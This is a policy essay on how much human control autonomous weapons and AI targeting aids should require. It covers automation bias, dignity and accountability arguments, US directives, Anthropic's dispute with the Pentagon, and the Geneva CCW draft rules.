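The default is strict, and would forbid a human from authorising a machine's single nomination in dynamic targeting, which is how the duty officer approved the strike on the truck. The experiments only partly support ranking selection from a list above authorisation of a single nomination, because people followed a wrong top-three list much as they followed a wrong single recommendation. The default might prevent more errors if it allowed authorisation with independent verification and forbade selection from a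 ranked list without it.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and restricting the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal differs mainly in how it treats weapons that the rules don't mention. They prefer to forbid low levels of human control unless states have agreed to them, which guards against unforeseen weapons. But if exceptions needed unanimous consent, one reluctant government could hold up an exception for a harmless system.

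### Whether a machine's decision violates dignity

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war people must acknowledge the personhood of those they kill. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody has decided that this person should die, and he finds this absence of human intention "profoundly disrespectful". Burri objects that a lion hunting its prey isn't disrespectful, and neither is a robot that attacks an enemy combatant as its programmers intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this comparison reduces a decision about a life to a check that the target is legitimate.

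The lion analogy doesn't settle much, because a lion acts on its own, whereas a commander sends a weapon. The complaint about dignity is better directed at that commander. Yet commanders have long killed people they never considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. If dignity requires someone to think about each person, much ordinary artillery fire violates it too. If it requires only that a human intend to kill the fighters in a certain place, a commander who sends a munition against launcher crews in an otherwise empty valley may satisfy it.

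Requiring a human to approve each strike does not guarantee respect for the person targeted. An officer who approves killing a man after 20 seconds, having checked only that the target is male, has hardly acknowledged him as a person. The argument from dignity therefore supports deliberation about each target more than it supports human authorisation alone.

The most serious reply is that a more accurate machine may spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that weapons free of fear and anger, and built to hold fire when in doubt, might obey the law of war better than soldiers do, although he admitted that this faced "daunting problems". Suppose that human decision-makers mistakenly kill ten civilians in every 100 strikes, and that a machine would kill four. If humans had to make the decisions, six more civilians would die in every 100 strikes. Those civilians have dignity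 too, and it would be hard to justify their deaths to their families on the ground that only a human should decide to kill enemy fighters.

That reply depends on figures nobody has established for strikes in towns. It also assumes an army must choose between the human and the accurate machine. Under a machine check, the commander decides and the software warns her about the clinic, and that warning may save most of the six. The dilemma remains only where human participation itself makes results worse, as when people overrule software that is right. Dignity would not seem a good enough reason to accept a large, well-measured loss of life in such cases, but a human decision might be worth keeping if the loss were small or uncertain, particularly when the target is a person. Dignity has little bearing on intercepting an unmanned missile.

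### The approver who takes the blame

Putting an officer in the process to bear accountability risks making her a scapegoat if she cannot check the nominations she approves. The commander can claim to have followed the approved list, and the manufacturer can claim to have supplied only advice, which leaves the blame with the officer who pressed the key.

Punishing her for errors she could not have seen on her screen would be unfair, and would only teach her to refuse more nominations, whether or not they were correct. The Army board may have made this mistake when it recommended reprimanding the Patriot's tactical director.

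A fair test of the approver's responsibility is whether they had evidence that could have exposed the error, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse without a penalty. If any of these was missing, whoever arranged the work is mostly responsible. For Lavender, that would include the commanders who reportedly accepted a list with about one wrong name in ten. At Minab, it might include those who left an outdated record uncorrected and those who demanded a large first strike at short notice.

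Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is slightly overstated, because an officer who scatters mines in a market is answerable for laying them, even though he has no control over them afterwards. But the claim is right about the approver, who had no choice comparable to the officer's decision to lay the mines.

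States can also pay compensation even if no one is convicted. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this could not replace criminal trials, because reparation from a state and punishment of an individual serve different purposes. An army could still offer compensation promptly while it works out who, if anyone, was at fault.

### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 does not require an individual human decision. The 2012 edition allowed supervised weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks that came too fast or in large numbers, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. It also let senior officials authorise exceptions to its limits, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider a weakness of any purely national policy. The current standard of appropriate judgment relies on reviews of a weapon's design.

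According to NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI that starts actions under human monitoring, and says that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war but leaves open whether a human must decide on each target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but this claim is about current practice and doesn't rule out adopting completely autonomous systems later.

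The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the policy on autonomous weapons, and that period ended around September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since, so the January 2023 edition seems to be the latest public one. The Pentagon may have changed the policy without telling the public, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

The armed forces are preparing to use more such weapons. In December, Vincent reported that the Pentagon had set deadlines for organising a new Autonomous Warfare Command, two months after Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

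Congress has used defence bills mainly to keep itself informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision sets a minimum level of human control, but the committees should learn of any revision to the directive even if the public does not.

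### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which used the company's language model Claude in the Iran war, fell out over the military use of AI. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

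Anthropic's two reasons could lead to different results. Better software would eventually resolve the worry about reliability, but the demand that a human make the final decision could remain however much the software improves.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected governments and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on weapons. A commander also needs to know that software will keep working during an operation its maker dislikes. But the maker may know best how its model fails, and a company is ordinarily free to decline a sale. If the law does not require a human to decide on each target, the phrase "any lawful purpose" could also cover the weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

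Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's condition, a hurried officer who approved every nomination would have met it.

### Britain, Russia and Turkey

Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons able to understand "higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do this, so the definition postponed the question of what role humans must have. A House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with those of other countries. Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for human involvement that suits the context, through either real-time supervision or limits set in advance.

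Rules for a particular campaign can require a person to choose each target even when national policy does not. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself, within an area its operator chose. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit this, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

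Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to another United Nations transcript, from a meeting earlier that month, Turkey said that control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not mean constant, direct control at every phase. A state could hold either position and still delegate attacks to machines within limits.

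### The draft rules in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has drafted elements of a possible instrument. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), shows how far states had moved towards agreement.

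Under that draft, states need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. They should have a human assess the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself. A munition that nobody can recall could meet this last condition by ditching in a reservoir after forty minutes.

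The draft therefore requires answerability and a human legal judgement, but it permits delegation within limits. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists, among the questions delegates had discussed, whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target.

Under the draft, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible" the effects of automation bias. It doesn't specify these measures, though elsewhere it recommends understandable interfaces and training in what a weapon can and cannot do. Because the draft uses "should", even a binding treaty that adopted this sentence might not create a firm duty.

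The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgment. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. The United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch does not list the sentence on automation bias among the cuts, which suggests but does not prove that it survived.

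Delegates also argued over the word "human". Human Rights Watch had urged them to attach it to both "judgment" and "control", but the transcripts suggest that they settled on "control and human judgment". That wording leaves room to argue that software may exercise some of the control.

The report's definition affects which of the five arrangements the rules would cover. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have determined, such as a formation they have identified, not a category within which the weapon chooses. By that reading, the column of tanks that a drone pilot marks would qualify as a specific group, but the wood where he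 suspects there are tanks would not.

Software such as Lavender mostly falls outside the definition, because a human approves its nominations. This leaves an awkward gap, since the sentence on automation bias would apply to weapons that attack without approval but not to the decision-support systems whose users have to resist that bias every day. According to EJIL: Talk!, the definition might cover some sensors and analysis software if they can feed a network that selects and attacks targets by itself. But a state could still keep its targeting software outside the rules by having an officer press a key to approve the software's nominations.

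A News reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties to the convention gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief stressed that a treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

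Seventy of the convention's 128 parties had supported negotiating a binding treaty by September, but the parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia oppose one. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the ban on anti-personnel mines. They might get stricter rules on human control, but those rules would bind only the states that joined.
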